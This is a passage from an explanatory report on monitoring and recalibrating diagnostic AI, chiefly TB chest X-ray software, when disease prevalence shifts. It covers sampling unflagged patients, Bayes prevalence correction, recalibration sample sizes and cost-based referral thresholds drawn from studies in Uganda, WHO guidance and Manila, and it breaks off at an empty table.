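| Moving the model from community hospitals to academic ones | Yes |
| Moving the model from academic hospitals to community ones | No |
| Fewer BNP (heart failure) or D-dimer (blood clot) tests at one hospital | Yes |
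| A more sensitive troponin (heart damage) test at two hospitals | No |
| The COVID-19 pandemic as a whole | No |
| April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19 | Yes |

In the COVID-19 results, combining several months hid a change that was visible over two weeks. A short window is more current but includes fewer patients, which makes small changes harder to detect. Lipton and colleagues describe the same trade-off for prevalence estimates.

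Some of the shifts were harmful. When the researchers moved a model from community to academic hospitals, its AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. After doctors began ordering fewer BNP and D-dimer tests, whose results the model used as inputs, its AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. This change in testing had nothing to do with prevalence in the strict sense.

Subasri and colleagues could measure the harm only because they later looked up which patients had died. The alarms did not show whether the model had become less accurate, or by how much. The study also simulated monitoring with old records, and its model predicted outcomes rather than diagnosing disease, so it is only indirect evidence about diagnostic tools. The researchers caution that settings such as the alarm threshold would need adjusting for each new model and hospital.

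### Testing some of the unflagged patients

A hospital can instead confirm the diagnoses of a small random sample of patients. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes tracking a model's performance over time as an effective way to detect label shift, but difficult in practice because someone has to keep determining the correct diagnoses. Sampling limits that work, and the hospital doesn't have to assume that the tool is as accurate as it was elsewhere.

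The sample has to include unflagged patients. A TB clinic that gives Xpert tests only to patients the software flags can measure the software's PPV, but not how many cases it misses. If the software's sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the clinic would find fewer cases and might conclude that tuberculosis had become less common.

For a simple random sample of all patients, the number to test is approximately

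n = 1.96² × π × (1 − π) / d²

where π is the prevalence that the hospital expects and d is the margin of error it will accept, with 95% confidence. If it expects 10% and wants to be within 3 percentage points, it needs to test 385 patients. A screening van that expects 0.5% and wants to be within a quarter of a percentage point needs about 3,060, which may be too many to afford.

A clinic that already tests everyone the software flags can estimate prevalence better by sampling only the unflagged patients. Suppose 1,000 people attend, 100 of them have tuberculosis, and the software has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. It flags 360 people, and confirmatory tests find tuberculosis in 90 of them. The clinic then tests a random sample of 200 of the 640 unflagged people.

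About three of the 200 will have tuberculosis. Scaling up from 200 to 640 gives about ten missed cases and an estimated prevalence of 10%. Because three is a small number, the 95% confidence interval for the missed cases runs from about 2 to 28, which puts prevalence between 9.2% and 11.8%. Using the flag-rate equation on the same 1,000 people would give an interval of about 5% to 15%, even if the clinic knew the software's exact accuracy.

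The sample gives a much less precise estimate of sensitivity. The software would have caught 98% of people with tuberculosis if it missed 2 cases, but only 76% if it missed 28. To narrow that range, the clinic would have to test many more unflagged people or combine several months of results. The clinic could still rule out a drop in sensitivity to 50%, as in Maputo, because about 90 of the 640 unflagged people would then have tuberculosis, and a sample of 200 would be expected to include about 28 of them.

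Patients have to be chosen at random, because if doctors pick the unflagged patients who worry them, the sample will contain too many cases. Refusals can also distort the result. In the East African survey, 19 of the 244 pregnant participants declined the HIV test, and they were on average younger and more educated than those who accepted. Edwards and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to tested participants who resembled the refusers. The correction raised the estimate only from 2.4% to 2.5%, but it might matter more in a clinic where the sickest patients cannot produce sputum.

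The confirmatory test can also be wrong. If Xpert misses some cases, the sample will underestimate prevalence, and the clinic can correct the estimate with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using Xpert's sensitivity and specificity. Those figures may differ between groups of patients. Sputum tests miss many cases among people with advanced HIV disease, so the clinic might need to add culture or a urine test for them.

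A clinic could test a small sample of patients every month and a larger one whenever the automated comparison detects a noticeable change in the scores or images. The confirmed diagnoses would then show whether prevalence, the software's accuracy or both had changed.

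## How can the AI's probabilities be corrected for local prevalence?

A hospital that knows its own prevalence can adjust a model's probabilities with one multiplication. The result is correct if the original probabilities were well calibrated and only prevalence has changed. Otherwise, the hospital may have to recalibrate the model on its own patients' confirmed diagnoses, which can also be wrong.

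### The formula

By Bayes' rule, a well-calibrated model's odds for a patient combine the training prevalence with the likelihood ratio of that patient's X-ray:

old odds = training prevalence odds × likelihood ratio

Under pure prior shift, the same X-ray has the same likelihood ratio in the new hospital, where

new odds = local prevalence odds × likelihood ratio

Dividing one equation by the other removes the likelihood ratio, which nobody then has to know:

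new odds = old odds × (local prevalence odds ÷ training prevalence odds)

Suppose 5% of a model's training patients had tuberculosis (odds of 1 to 19), and the model gives a new patient a 20% chance of having it (odds of 1 to 4). At a hospital where 20% of patients have tuberculosis, the prevalence odds are 4.75 times those in the training data. Multiplying the patient's odds by 4.75 raises them from 0.25 to 1.19, a 54% chance. In a screening van where prevalence is 0.5%, the prevalence odds are about a tenth of those in training, and the same patient's chance is 2.3%.

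| Model's original probability | Corrected for 0.5% prevalence | Corrected for 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 20% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 54% |
| 60% | 13% | 88% |
| 95% | 64% | 99% |

Saerens and colleagues repeat this adjustment in every round of the EM method described in the previous section. Flores and colleagues split it into two steps, first removing the effect of the training prevalence and then applying the local prevalence. The first step turns the 20% into 83%, which would be this patient's chance of being ill if half of all patients were ill. If the developer supplied that figure, hospitals would not need to find out the training prevalence.

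For models with several possible diagnoses, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes multiplying each diagnosis's probability by the ratio of its local frequency to its frequency in the training data. The results then need rescaling so that they add up to 100%. In the example, tuberculosis is four times as common as in training, so its probability rises from 20% to 80% before rescaling and is 54% afterward.

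The formula needs the share of sick patients in the training data, which is easy to confuse with the prevalence at the hospital those patients came from. The two may differ. Suppose 5% of that hospital's patients had tuberculosis, but the developers balanced the data so that half of the training patients did. At a new hospital with 20% prevalence, the model's 20% probability for the patient should fall to 6%. Someone who took the 5% from a description of the training hospital would instead raise it to 54%.

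### A change of intercept

Many risk calculators use logistic regression, which adds up a patient's risk factors on a logarithmic scale:

log-odds of disease = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The x's are the patient's data, such as age or temperature, and each β is the weight the model gives to one of them. The intercept, α, is the same for every patient. Multiplying the odds by a number adds that number's logarithm to the log-odds, so correcting for prevalence changes only the intercept. In the example, α rises by 1.56 for the hospital and falls by 2.35 for the van. The same correction applies to a neural network's final output.

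An error in the prevalence estimate also multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. If the hospital believes its prevalence is 20% when it is 10%, all the corrected odds are 2.25 times too high. The resulting error in percentage points is largest for patients with mid-range probabilities and small for those near 0% or 100%.

The previous section compared two ways of estimating prevalence among 1,000 patients, 10% of whom had tuberculosis. With that prevalence, the patient whom the software originally gave a 20% chance of tuberculosis has a corrected chance of 35%. Counting flags gave a prevalence interval of about 5% to 15%, so the corrected chance could be anywhere from 20% to 46%. Testing everyone the software flagged and a sample of the others gave 9.2% to 11.8%, which narrows the corrected chance to between 32% and 39%.

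Godau and colleagues repeated their experiments with slightly wrong prevalences and found that the correction still worked well. But none of their diseases was as rare as tuberculosis is among people screened in a van. For a disease that rare, an error of half a percentage point in the prevalence can double everyone's estimated odds of having it.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The formula carries over any miscalibration in the model. Suppose the prevalence of tuberculosis was 5% at the training hospital, and only 10% of the patients to whom the model gave a 20% chance of tuberculosis had it. At a hospital with 20% prevalence, such patients have a 35% chance of tuberculosis, but the formula gives 54%, so the error grows from 10 percentage points to about 20.

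In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) used text instead of medical data to test how much the correction can help a poorly calibrated model. They studied models that assign probabilities to options supplied by the user. For one of these, a commercial product called Jev, the training frequencies for the tasks were unknown, so they used the average of its predictions on development examples in their place. The same substitute might work for a language model, which also has no count of sick training patients.

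Correction without labelled examples reduced Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two tasks where its calibration was worst. On hate speech, the error had been about 28 points before the class frequencies changed, so most of the error remained. The effect on the other three tasks was not statistically significant. Recalibration with labelled examples reduced the error much further. Iqbal and colleagues also point out that the correction cannot raise a probability of zero, because it works by multiplying the model's probabilities.

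*Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification* (2025) warns that prevalence correction may reduce accuracy instead of improving it, depending partly on the quality of the model's learned features.

This problem is especially severe for TB X-ray software, because its scores usually aren't probabilities. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* compares qXR scores with Xpert results in data from the Ugandan screening trial. Xpert was positive for 0.8% of people who scored between 0.1 and 0.2, 2.5% of those who scored between 0.4 and 0.59, and 23.7% of those who scored 0.9 or above.

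No single prevalence correction would turn these scores into probabilities. Such a correction multiplies all the odds by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio between them. If the scores are read as probabilities, the odds at 0.95 are about 108 times the odds at 0.15. In Uganda, the odds of a positive Xpert were only about 39 times as high in the top group, centred on 0.95, as in the group centred on 0.15.

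The Ugandan researchers instead fitted curves that gave the chance of a positive Xpert at each score and could only rise with the score. Each of four groups had its own curve. The chance reached 2% at a score of 0.47 in men under 40, 0.53 in older men, 0.52 in younger women and 0.89 in older women. A clinic that used one curve for everyone would therefore overestimate the risk of many older women.

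Curves like these need local confirmed cases. In Yichang, China, 11 of 2,995 people (0.4%) with scores between 0.44 and 0.56 had confirmed tuberculosis, according to *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (2025), compared with the 2.5% at similar scores in Uganda. Differences in software, patients or testing could explain the gap. Radiologists in Yichang suspected tuberculosis in only 26 of the 2,995, and the rest may never have had a confirmatory test.

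A locally fitted curve already accounts for local prevalence, so the clinic should not apply the formula on top of it. If prevalence changes later, the clinic can use the formula, replacing the training prevalence with the prevalence among the people in the study it used to fit the curve.

### Why one temperature is not enough

Temperature scaling failed to correct for prevalence in Godau and colleagues' experiments. It divides a network's raw outputs by a single number, t. With two classes, this divides the log-odds by t, so a t above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and a t below 1 moves them away from it.

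When prevalence falls, a correction has to move high probabilities toward 50% and low ones further from it. In the earlier example of a fall from 50% to 10%, reducing a probability of 90% to 50% would require an infinitely large t, while reducing 10% to about 1% would require a t of 0.5. No t could change a probability of exactly 50%, because its log-odds are zero.

Godau and colleagues therefore add a second adjustment, b, which raises or lowers the output for each class:

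corrected output = raw output ÷ t + b

They call this affine scaling, in which t corrects for overconfidence and b adjusts the probabilities to the new prevalence. To find t and b, a computer fits the probabilities to labelled images from the model's development, weighting each image by its class's prevalence at the new hospital divided by that class's share of the development images. If half of those images show disease and the new hospital's prevalence is 10%, each diseased image gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and each healthy one a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Healthy images then count nine times as much in total as diseased ones, which matches the new hospital's prevalence.

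The only diagnostic information this correction needs from the new hospital is an estimate of prevalence. A hospital that bought its software would still need the developer to supply either the labelled images used in development or the model's outputs for them.

The researchers measured the benefit as the reduction in expected cost. To calculate expected cost, they multiplied each class's prevalence by the rate of each kind of mistake and by the cost of that mistake, then added the results. In the 24 tasks with two classes, recalibration reduced expected cost by an average of 25%. They gave every mistake the same cost, so this is the fall in wrong decisions mentioned earlier, equivalent to going from 12 mistakes per 100 patients to 9. A missed case of tuberculosis usually does more harm than a false alarm, and the reduction could be larger or smaller if the costs reflected that difference.

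Godau and colleagues say a hospital must still test the adjusted model on its own data. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* extends the procedure by estimating the new prevalence from unlabelled images, and reports that these estimates were accurate.

### Recalibrating on local diagnoses

A hospital that has confirmed diagnoses for its own patients can compare them with the model's predictions and adjust for whatever differences it finds. The usual method fits two numbers, a and b:

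log-odds of disease = a + b × the model's log-odds

A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means that the model's probabilities are too extreme. The hospital can fit the intercept alone, holding the slope at 1, or fit both. It can also refit the whole model, estimating a new weight for every input.

In *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* (2023), Ogero, Ndiritu and colleagues recalibrated a model from Malawi that predicts whether a child with pneumonia will die in hospital. Among 30,343 children admitted to 20 Kenyan hospitals between 2014 and 2018, the model's calibration slope was 1.04, close to the ideal of 1, but its intercept was 0.81, so the children's odds of dying were about 2.2 times as high as predicted. Adjusting the slope and intercept brought the intercept down to 0.04.

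Some of the improvement was later lost. Among 20,326 children admitted to the same hospitals over the next three years, the calibration intercept was about 0.13 and the slope 1.08. The share with severely low blood oxygen had risen from 13% to 24%, and the share who died from 8.1% to 9.6%. Ogero and colleagues also recalibrated three models from Uganda, and none of the four was perfectly calibrated in later patients. These models predict death rather than diagnose disease, but a diagnostic model could become outdated in the same way.

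Changing only the intercept is not always enough. *Calibration* reports that in a test in Innsbruck, the heart-disease model built from European and American data had an intercept of −1.04, meaning its predicted odds were roughly 2.8 times too high, and a slope of 0.63, meaning its predictions were too extreme. Because heart disease was more common in Innsbruck than in the training data, the prevalence formula would have raised the odds by another 75%, leaving them nearly five times too high. Refitting the model improved its calibration.

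*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* adds that changing the intercept will typically not be enough for a model built from a small sample, because the model's predictions are probably also too extreme.

### How many confirmed cases?

Refitting the whole model on too few local patients can let chance patterns distort the new weights. According to Vergouwe (2017), the refitted model may then predict worse than the old one. Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, also preferred simple updates unless the local sample was relatively large.

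There is no agreed sample size for each method, but published minimums give a rough guide. *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies* (Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2005) suggests at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it for testing a model in a new place. *Calibration* cites a minimum of 200 of each for plotting a precise calibration curve. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calculates minimums for fitting a complete model in two examples, a foot-ulcer model with three weights and a kidney-injury model with nine. The intercept figures in this table come from a standard approximation for the margin of error when a disease is uncommon.

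| Method | What it can correct | Confirmed diagnoses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence formula | A change in prevalence alone | Enough to estimate prevalence, such as 385 patients for 10% ± 3 points |
| New intercept | Odds that are wrong by the same factor for everyone | With 25 cases, the odds may still be off by a factor of about 1.5; with 100 cases, about 1.2 |
| New intercept and slope | The above, plus probabilities that are too extreme or too moderate | About 100 people with the disease and 100 without |
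| New curve from score to probability | The above, plus scores that are not probabilities | About 200 with and 200 without |
| Full refit | The above, plus inputs whose meaning has changed | At least 27 cases among 453 people for three weights, or 89 among 511 for nine |

The minimum sample sizes for a full refit apply to models with very few inputs, so they understate how much data an X-ray network with millions of weights would need. Ogero and colleagues calculated a minimum of 1,619 children for the Malawian model. Even a model that meets its minimum can give very uncertain probabilities for individuals. If developers built the kidney-injury model from 795 people, Riley and colleagues expect that the 95% interval around a patient's risk would average 13 percentage points wide for white patients and 35 for Asian patients.

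In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) show how to calculate the required sample size by simulation for any kind of model. The size depends on how the hospital plans to update the model and how well it wants the updated model to perform.

Collecting 100 cases is easy for some clinics and almost impossible for others. A specialist ward with 50% prevalence would need to test about 200 patients, while a screening van at 0.5% would need to test about 20,000, including those its software didn't flag. The HIV clinic in Maputo had only 24 laboratory-confirmed cases among the patients whose X-rays the software scored in a year. Clinics that can't collect 100 cases may have to rely on the formula or share data with similar clinics.

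### The case against automatic recalibration

All of these methods can make a model's probabilities match local diagnoses, but that is not always an improvement. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) criticises the habit of adjusting a model as soon as it proves miscalibrated, without asking why.

In a hypothetical example, a model from Hospital A predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds that the model's predictions are wrong there and recalibrates it, but the errors actually arise because pathologists at the two hospitals examine tumours differently. If Hospital B's method is unusual, the recalibrated model will be worse than the original in most other places. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the recalibrated model will soon be worse even at Hospital B.

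Differences in practice and measurement can look like differences in risk. One prostate cancer model underestimated risk in later patients, possibly because doctors had started taking 12 tissue samples per biopsy instead of six and pathologists had changed how they graded tumours. Recorded high-grade cancer became more common, but a prevalence correction would treat the whole increase as a real rise in disease.

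The way clinics recorded family history also affected that model. Its developers used data from a screening trial that asked every participant about relatives with prostate cancer, while doctors in ordinary practice may record a family history only if a relative had an aggressive cancer. A recorded family history therefore indicates more risk in ordinary practice than it did in the trial. A new intercept would change everyone's predicted risk, including that of people with no family history, and leave the weight for family history wrong.

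Swaminathan and colleagues also object to recalibrating a model for one ethnic group without a causal explanation, as has happened repeatedly with the Framingham heart-disease model. Changing the intercept for a group is mathematically the same as adding race to the model.

Some researchers think "local" is an unclear instruction, because it could mean a continent, a city or a single ward. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, so studying a sepsis model separately in each would be impractical. But knowing that the way family history is recorded affects a prostate model is useful in any hospital.

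They criticize *Calibration*, among others, which advises hospitals to consider updating a model when they find poor calibration. The criticism seems a little harsh, because the article also lists referral patterns, treatment policies and measurement errors among the causes of poor calibration. But it does not tell hospitals to identify the cause before they update the model.

### When the records miss half the cases

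A model's disagreement with local diagnoses is most dangerous when the model is right and the diagnoses are incomplete. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients, 10% of whom have tuberculosis, and a model that gives the correct probability for each patient. To check the model, the clinic tests everyone's sputum, but the test misses half the cases.

| Group | Patients | Model's probability | People with tuberculosis | Positive tests | Recorded frequency |
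|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 250 | 25% |
| Medium risk | 2,000 | 15% | 300 | 150 | 7.5% |
| Low risk | 7,000 | 2.9% | 200 | 100 | 1.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 5% |

The model predicts twice as much tuberculosis as the clinic's records show. The clinic recalibrates it to match those records, and the model now looks perfectly calibrated.

Suppose the clinic then tests only people with at least a 10% chance of tuberculosis. With the original model, it would test the high-risk and medium-risk groups and find 400 cases a year. With the recalibrated model, the medium-risk group's probability falls to 7.5%, so the clinic doesn't test that group and finds only 250 cases. Its recorded prevalence is now 2.5%, though the true prevalence is still 10%. If the clinic recalibrates again and counts untested people as healthy, the medium-risk group's probability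 will fall almost to zero.

The prevalence formula would lead to the same error if the clinic took its 5% prevalence from the same records. Correcting from 10% to 5% would lower the medium-risk group's probability to 7.7%, again below the cut-off.

Real records may miss some groups more than others. Sputum tests miss many cases in people with advanced HIV disease, so a model recalibrated to those tests could underestimate how often these patients have tuberculosis. In Maputo, counting all 116 tuberculosis diagnoses instead of only the 24 confirmed by a laboratory makes the prevalence odds more than eight times as high, and every patient's corrected odds would be higher by the same factor.

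The problem also exists on a national scale. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* notes that more than ten million people develop tuberculosis each year, and that over three million of them are never reported to public health authorities. Some of these people may receive treatment from private doctors, but a hospital that relied on official case reports to estimate prevalence would still underestimate it.

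The same diagnostic code can also be more reliable in one place than in another. *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index*, from the CLAI group at Massachusetts General Hospital, contrasts diagnoses backed by a specialist's evaluation with codes that staff assign under time pressure. The group's index rates the reliability of each patient's diagnostic data from the structure of the medical record, without needing confirmed outcomes.

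### Finding the cause first

Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once a hospital has looked for the cause of the miscalibration. In one of their examples, a model for predicting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, underestimated the risk in stroke patients at an academic hospital. Its developers had used people from the general community, who were at lower risk, so it makes sense to correct for the stroke patients' higher underlying risk.

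Other causes need different remedies. If staff record an input differently, the hospital can change how they record it or refit the weight for that input. If two hospitals define a disease differently, someone has to decide which definition the model should predict. The difference may appear only in the hospitals' documentation, as Liu and colleagues found with the missing tumour subtype. If the local test misses cases, the hospital can find out how many by applying a better test to a random sample of patients. In the example above, learning that the sputum test catches only half of cases would let the clinic correct the recorded 5% to 10% without changing the model.

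A hospital with some confirmed diagnoses can also check whether prevalence explains the error. It can compare the change in intercept predicted by the prevalence formula with the change that best fits its own patients. In Innsbruck, the formula predicts a change of +0.56, but the change that best fit the patients was −1.04, so prevalence cannot explain the error. This comparison cannot reveal under-diagnosis if both figures come from the same incomplete records, because both will be wrong in the same way. In that case, the hospital needs an estimate of prevalence from another source, such as a survey that used a more sensitive test.

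Many hospitals lack the expertise and data to look for causes, as Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge, and waiting can also harm patients. They give the example of a heart-attack model whose probabilities are 20 times too low. A patient with a 40% risk would be told it is 2% and would go without preventive treatment.

How long a hospital should wait before correcting the probabilities depends on how much it knows about why prevalence differs. When software moves from a specialist ward to a screening van, prevalence may fall a hundredfold for obvious reasons, so the hospital has good grounds for applying the formula. If two similar hospitals differ by a factor of two and nobody knows why, the difference could easily come from testing or record-keeping, so the hospital has more reason to investigate before applying it. In either case, it should keep the model's original scores so that it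 can redo the correction if its estimate of prevalence turns out to be wrong.

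## How should a clinic choose its cut-off?

A clinic that has a reliable estimate of each patient's chance of tuberculosis still has to decide how high that chance must be to justify a sputum test. The right cut-off depends on how much worse it is to send a sick person home untested than to test a healthy one.

### The cost rule

Let p be a patient's chance of having tuberculosis, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse it is to leave a sick person untested than to test them. Testing the patient has an average cost of (1 − p) × F, and not testing has an average cost of p × M. Testing is the better choice when the second figure is larger, which rearranges to

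test if p > F / (F + M)

The cut-off is 1/50, or 2%, if a miss is 49 times as bad as a needless test, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Flores and colleagues credit Pauker and Kassirer with an early version of this rule in medicine.

Each action needs its own cut-off. Tuberculosis treatment takes months and can have serious side effects, so treating a healthy person does far more harm than testing one. If a miss were only four times as bad as needless treatment, the cut-off for starting treatment would be a 20% probability of disease. The same clinic could sensibly test people at 2% but treat them without laboratory confirmation only at 20% or above.

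The formula does not include prevalence, so a 2% chance of tuberculosis that justifies a test in a specialist ward also justifies one in a screening van, provided that a missed case and an unnecessary test have the same consequences in both. But a clinic that uses uncorrected scores has to adjust the threshold for prevalence. The previous section's model learned from patients with a prevalence of 5%. It gives a patient whose true chance is 2% an uncorrected probability of only 0.4% where prevalence is 20%, but 18% in a van where prevalence is 0.5%.

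The hypothetical tool from the first section, with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, shows how much the rule's advice can change.

| Prevalence | Chance of disease if flagged | Chance of disease if not flagged | Whom to test under a 2% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.07% | Nobody, unless a higher threshold picks out people at greater risk |
| 10% | 25% | 1.6% | Everyone flagged |
| 50% | 75% | 12.5% | Everyone |

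Many programmes instead choose a target sensitivity, such as 90%. Under pure prior shift, the threshold that meets this target is the same at every prevalence, so it can't follow the cost rule. This fixed threshold leads to too many tests where disease is rare and too few where it is common. In the last row, a programme that met its 90% target would still send home people with a one-in-eight chance of tuberculosis.

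The rule also requires less of a model than perfect calibration. Flores and colleagues point out that a model calibrated only at the cut-off can support the right decisions, as long as people above the cut-off have a higher chance of disease than the cut-off and people below it have a lower one. If a clinic is unsure of its prevalence, the model must be calibrated over a wider range. For example, if the model described earlier might be used at any prevalence from 0.5% to 20%, its uncorrected probabilities would have to be reliable from 0.4% to 18%.

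### Fifty tests for each case in Uganda

TB X-ray software rarely gives probabilities, so a programme has to find out which score corresponds to a 2% chance of TB. The Ugandan study *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* did this with data from the CHASE-TB trial, which screened 52,835 people aged 15 and over between June 2022 and March 2024, whether or not they had symptoms. At first, staff asked for sputum only from people who scored at least 0.5 on qXR. They lowered the cut-off to 0.2 after a month and to 0.1 four months later. The researchers set and evaluated their thresholds using only the 45,758 people screened after the second change.

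Over the whole period, Xpert gave valid results for 7,219 people, and 382 of them tested positive. The last column of this table is calculated from the study's counts.

| qXR score | People tested | Positive | Tests for each positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.19 | 2,166 | 17 | 127 |
| 0.2–0.29 | 1,176 | 11 | 107 |
| 0.3–0.39 | 747 | 16 | 47 |
| 0.4–0.49 | 498 | 11 | 45 |
| 0.5–0.89 | 1,482 | 55 | 27 |
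| 0.9–1.0 | 1,148 | 272 | 4 |

These people needed an average of 19 tests for each positive result, which makes a threshold of 0.1 look efficient, but those at the bottom of the range needed 127. To choose a threshold, a programme should look at the people just above and just below it.

The researchers reasoned that if tests are scarce, the minimum chance of tuberculosis for testing someone should be about the same in every group. They chose 2%, or 50 tests per positive result, and used the curves described in the previous section to find the matching score for each sex and age group. They did the same for 1%, or 100 tests per positive result.

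| Group | Threshold for a 2% chance | Threshold for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.89 | 0.44 |

Two differences between the groups explain the high threshold for older women. Screening found tuberculosis in 1.2% of men and 0.3% of women, so the same score means less risk in a woman. Prevalence hardly varied with age, but 26% of people aged 40 and over scored at least 0.1, compared with 9% of younger people. The researchers attribute the higher scores to other lung conditions, including unrecognised old tuberculosis.

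Separate thresholds helped only slightly. The researchers compared them with a single threshold of 0.65, which gave the same specificity (96.1%) and so the same number of needless tests. Sensitivity was 76.9% with the four thresholds and 75.0% with the single one, so the four would catch about two more of every 100 people with tuberculosis. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.046), and not significant with the 1% thresholds or when the researchers counted Xpert's faintest positive results, called trace, as negative. They also measured the gain in the same people whose results they had used to set the thresholds, which tends to overstate a method's performance.

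The thresholds are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Among people under 40 who scored between 0.3 and 0.39, nine of 173 (5.2%) had a positive test, yet the fitted curves for younger men and women do not reach 2% until a score of about 0.5. Few people score in the middle of the range, so a handful of results can shift a curve substantially. A programme that copies this method should check its curves against the raw counts.

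Age and sex cost nothing to record, so using them may be worthwhile even if the gain is small. However, screening becomes less sensitive for some groups. An older woman who scored 0.8 would be sent home without a test, while a man of 30 who scored 0.5 would get one. The cost rule justifies this if her chance of tuberculosis really is lower than his, but a clinic should be ready to explain the decision to her.

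### The people nobody tested

Of the 52,835 people, 43,886 (83%) scored below 0.1, and staff did not ask them for sputum, so nobody knows how many had tuberculosis. For the main analysis, the researchers assumed that 0.1% of those who could produce sputum would have tested positive, based on another Ugandan study that tested everyone. They also tried other rates, up to 0.3%, the national survey's estimate for the whole population.

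| Assumed rate among people scoring below 0.1 | Sensitivity with four thresholds | Sensitivity with one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| 0.1% | 76.9% | 75.0% |
| 0.2% | 69.8% | 68.1% |
| 0.3% | 63.8% | 62.2% |

A small change in the assumed rate matters because it applies to so many people. If all of them could produce sputum, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 44 missed cases and a rate of 0.3% about 132, compared with the 382 that testing found. A threshold of 0.1 catches 89.9% of cases if the lower rate is right, which is close to WHO's target of 90% for a screening test, but 74.5% if the higher rate is right.

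The advantage of separate thresholds stays between 1.6 and 2.0 percentage points because the hidden cases lower both sensitivities. The thresholds don't change. A programme that follows the cost rule needs to know only how many people test positive near its threshold, whereas one with a sensitivity target also needs to know how many cases lie far below it.

### WHO's calibration study

WHO does not recommend a universal threshold for TB detection software. In its screening guideline, it calls calibrating the threshold for each product, setting and population "essential", because accuracy varied substantially between settings in the evaluations its guideline group reviewed, even with the same software at the same threshold. WHO (2025) kept its conditional recommendation of the software. In June 2025 it also announced that six products had met its performance standards, according to EATG's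 *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), but a programme that buys one of them still has to choose a threshold.

In April 2021, WHO and TDR, a research programme on tropical diseases, published a toolkit called *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, which describes the most thorough way to set a cut-off locally. A screening programme X-rays a representative group of the people it plans to screen and tests everyone's sputum, whatever their score. This finds the cases among low scorers, which had to be guessed at in the Ugandan study.

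The study has to include enough people with tuberculosis to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. That takes 138 cases if the programme expects a sensitivity of 90%, and 384 if it expects 50%. The number of people it must test to find those cases depends on prevalence. The costs here use the toolkit's price of $13 a test and exclude staff and transport.

| Prevalence among people screened | People to test, expecting 90% sensitivity | Cost of the tests |
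|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27,600 | $358,800 |
| 2% | 6,900 | $89,700 |
| 10% | 1,380 | $17,940 |
| 20% | 690 | $8,970 |

WHO accepts that this may be too expensive where prevalence is below about 1%. A programme can instead use stored X-rays from 138 people with confirmed tuberculosis and 138 without it, but these people may not resemble those it will screen. Separate thresholds require a full sample for each group. Four groups by age and sex would require 552 confirmed cases, more than the Ugandan trial found among 52,835 people.

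The programme then uploads its results to an online tool and enters the size of the population, the prevalence and the price of a confirmatory test. The instructions for the prevalence box mention both the national rate and the rate among the people to be screened, which can differ greatly. Only the second is right here. The tool calculates the number of cases found and missed, the total cost of testing and the cost per case found for every possible threshold.

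The toolkit includes an invented example of prisons where 3% of people have tuberculosis and each test costs $20. At a threshold of 10 out of 100, the programme misses 14 cases and spends about $1.83 million, or $614 for each case it finds. At a threshold of 99, it spends $62,585, or $327 for each case it finds, but misses 93% of cases.

The cost per case is an average, like the 19 tests per case in Uganda, so it is a poor guide to where to set the cut-off. The example's figures imply a population of 100,000, of whom about 8,300 score below 10. Testing them too would cost about $167,000 and find the last 14 cases, at nearly $12,000 each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a miss, which is not one of the tool's inputs. The toolkit describes this cost as "less concrete" than the cost of unnecessary tests. It therefore provides F in the cost rule, but the programme must decide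 on M.

### Starting from the laboratory in Manila

A screening project in Tondo, a crowded and poor district of Manila, used a much quicker method. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) calls the WHO toolkit the most rigorous approach but says that some programmes may find it impractical. At the rate of tuberculosis the project found, following the toolkit would have meant testing roughly 3,200 people to get 138 cases, which would have taken about eight months at 30 tests a day, three days a week.

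In the project, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), radiologists reading X-rays in a mobile unit had already referred 224 of 641 people (35%) for Xpert. The team ran version 7 of CAD4TB on the same X-rays and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27, so a threshold of 27 would have referred the same number of people. The team chose 25 as a precaution.

It also calculated that the software could refer at most about 35% of the people screened, because the unit screened up to 87 people a day and the laboratory could take 30 samples from those the software flagged.

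| Threshold | People screened | Referred because of their score | Positive among those tested | Cases found per 100 people screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
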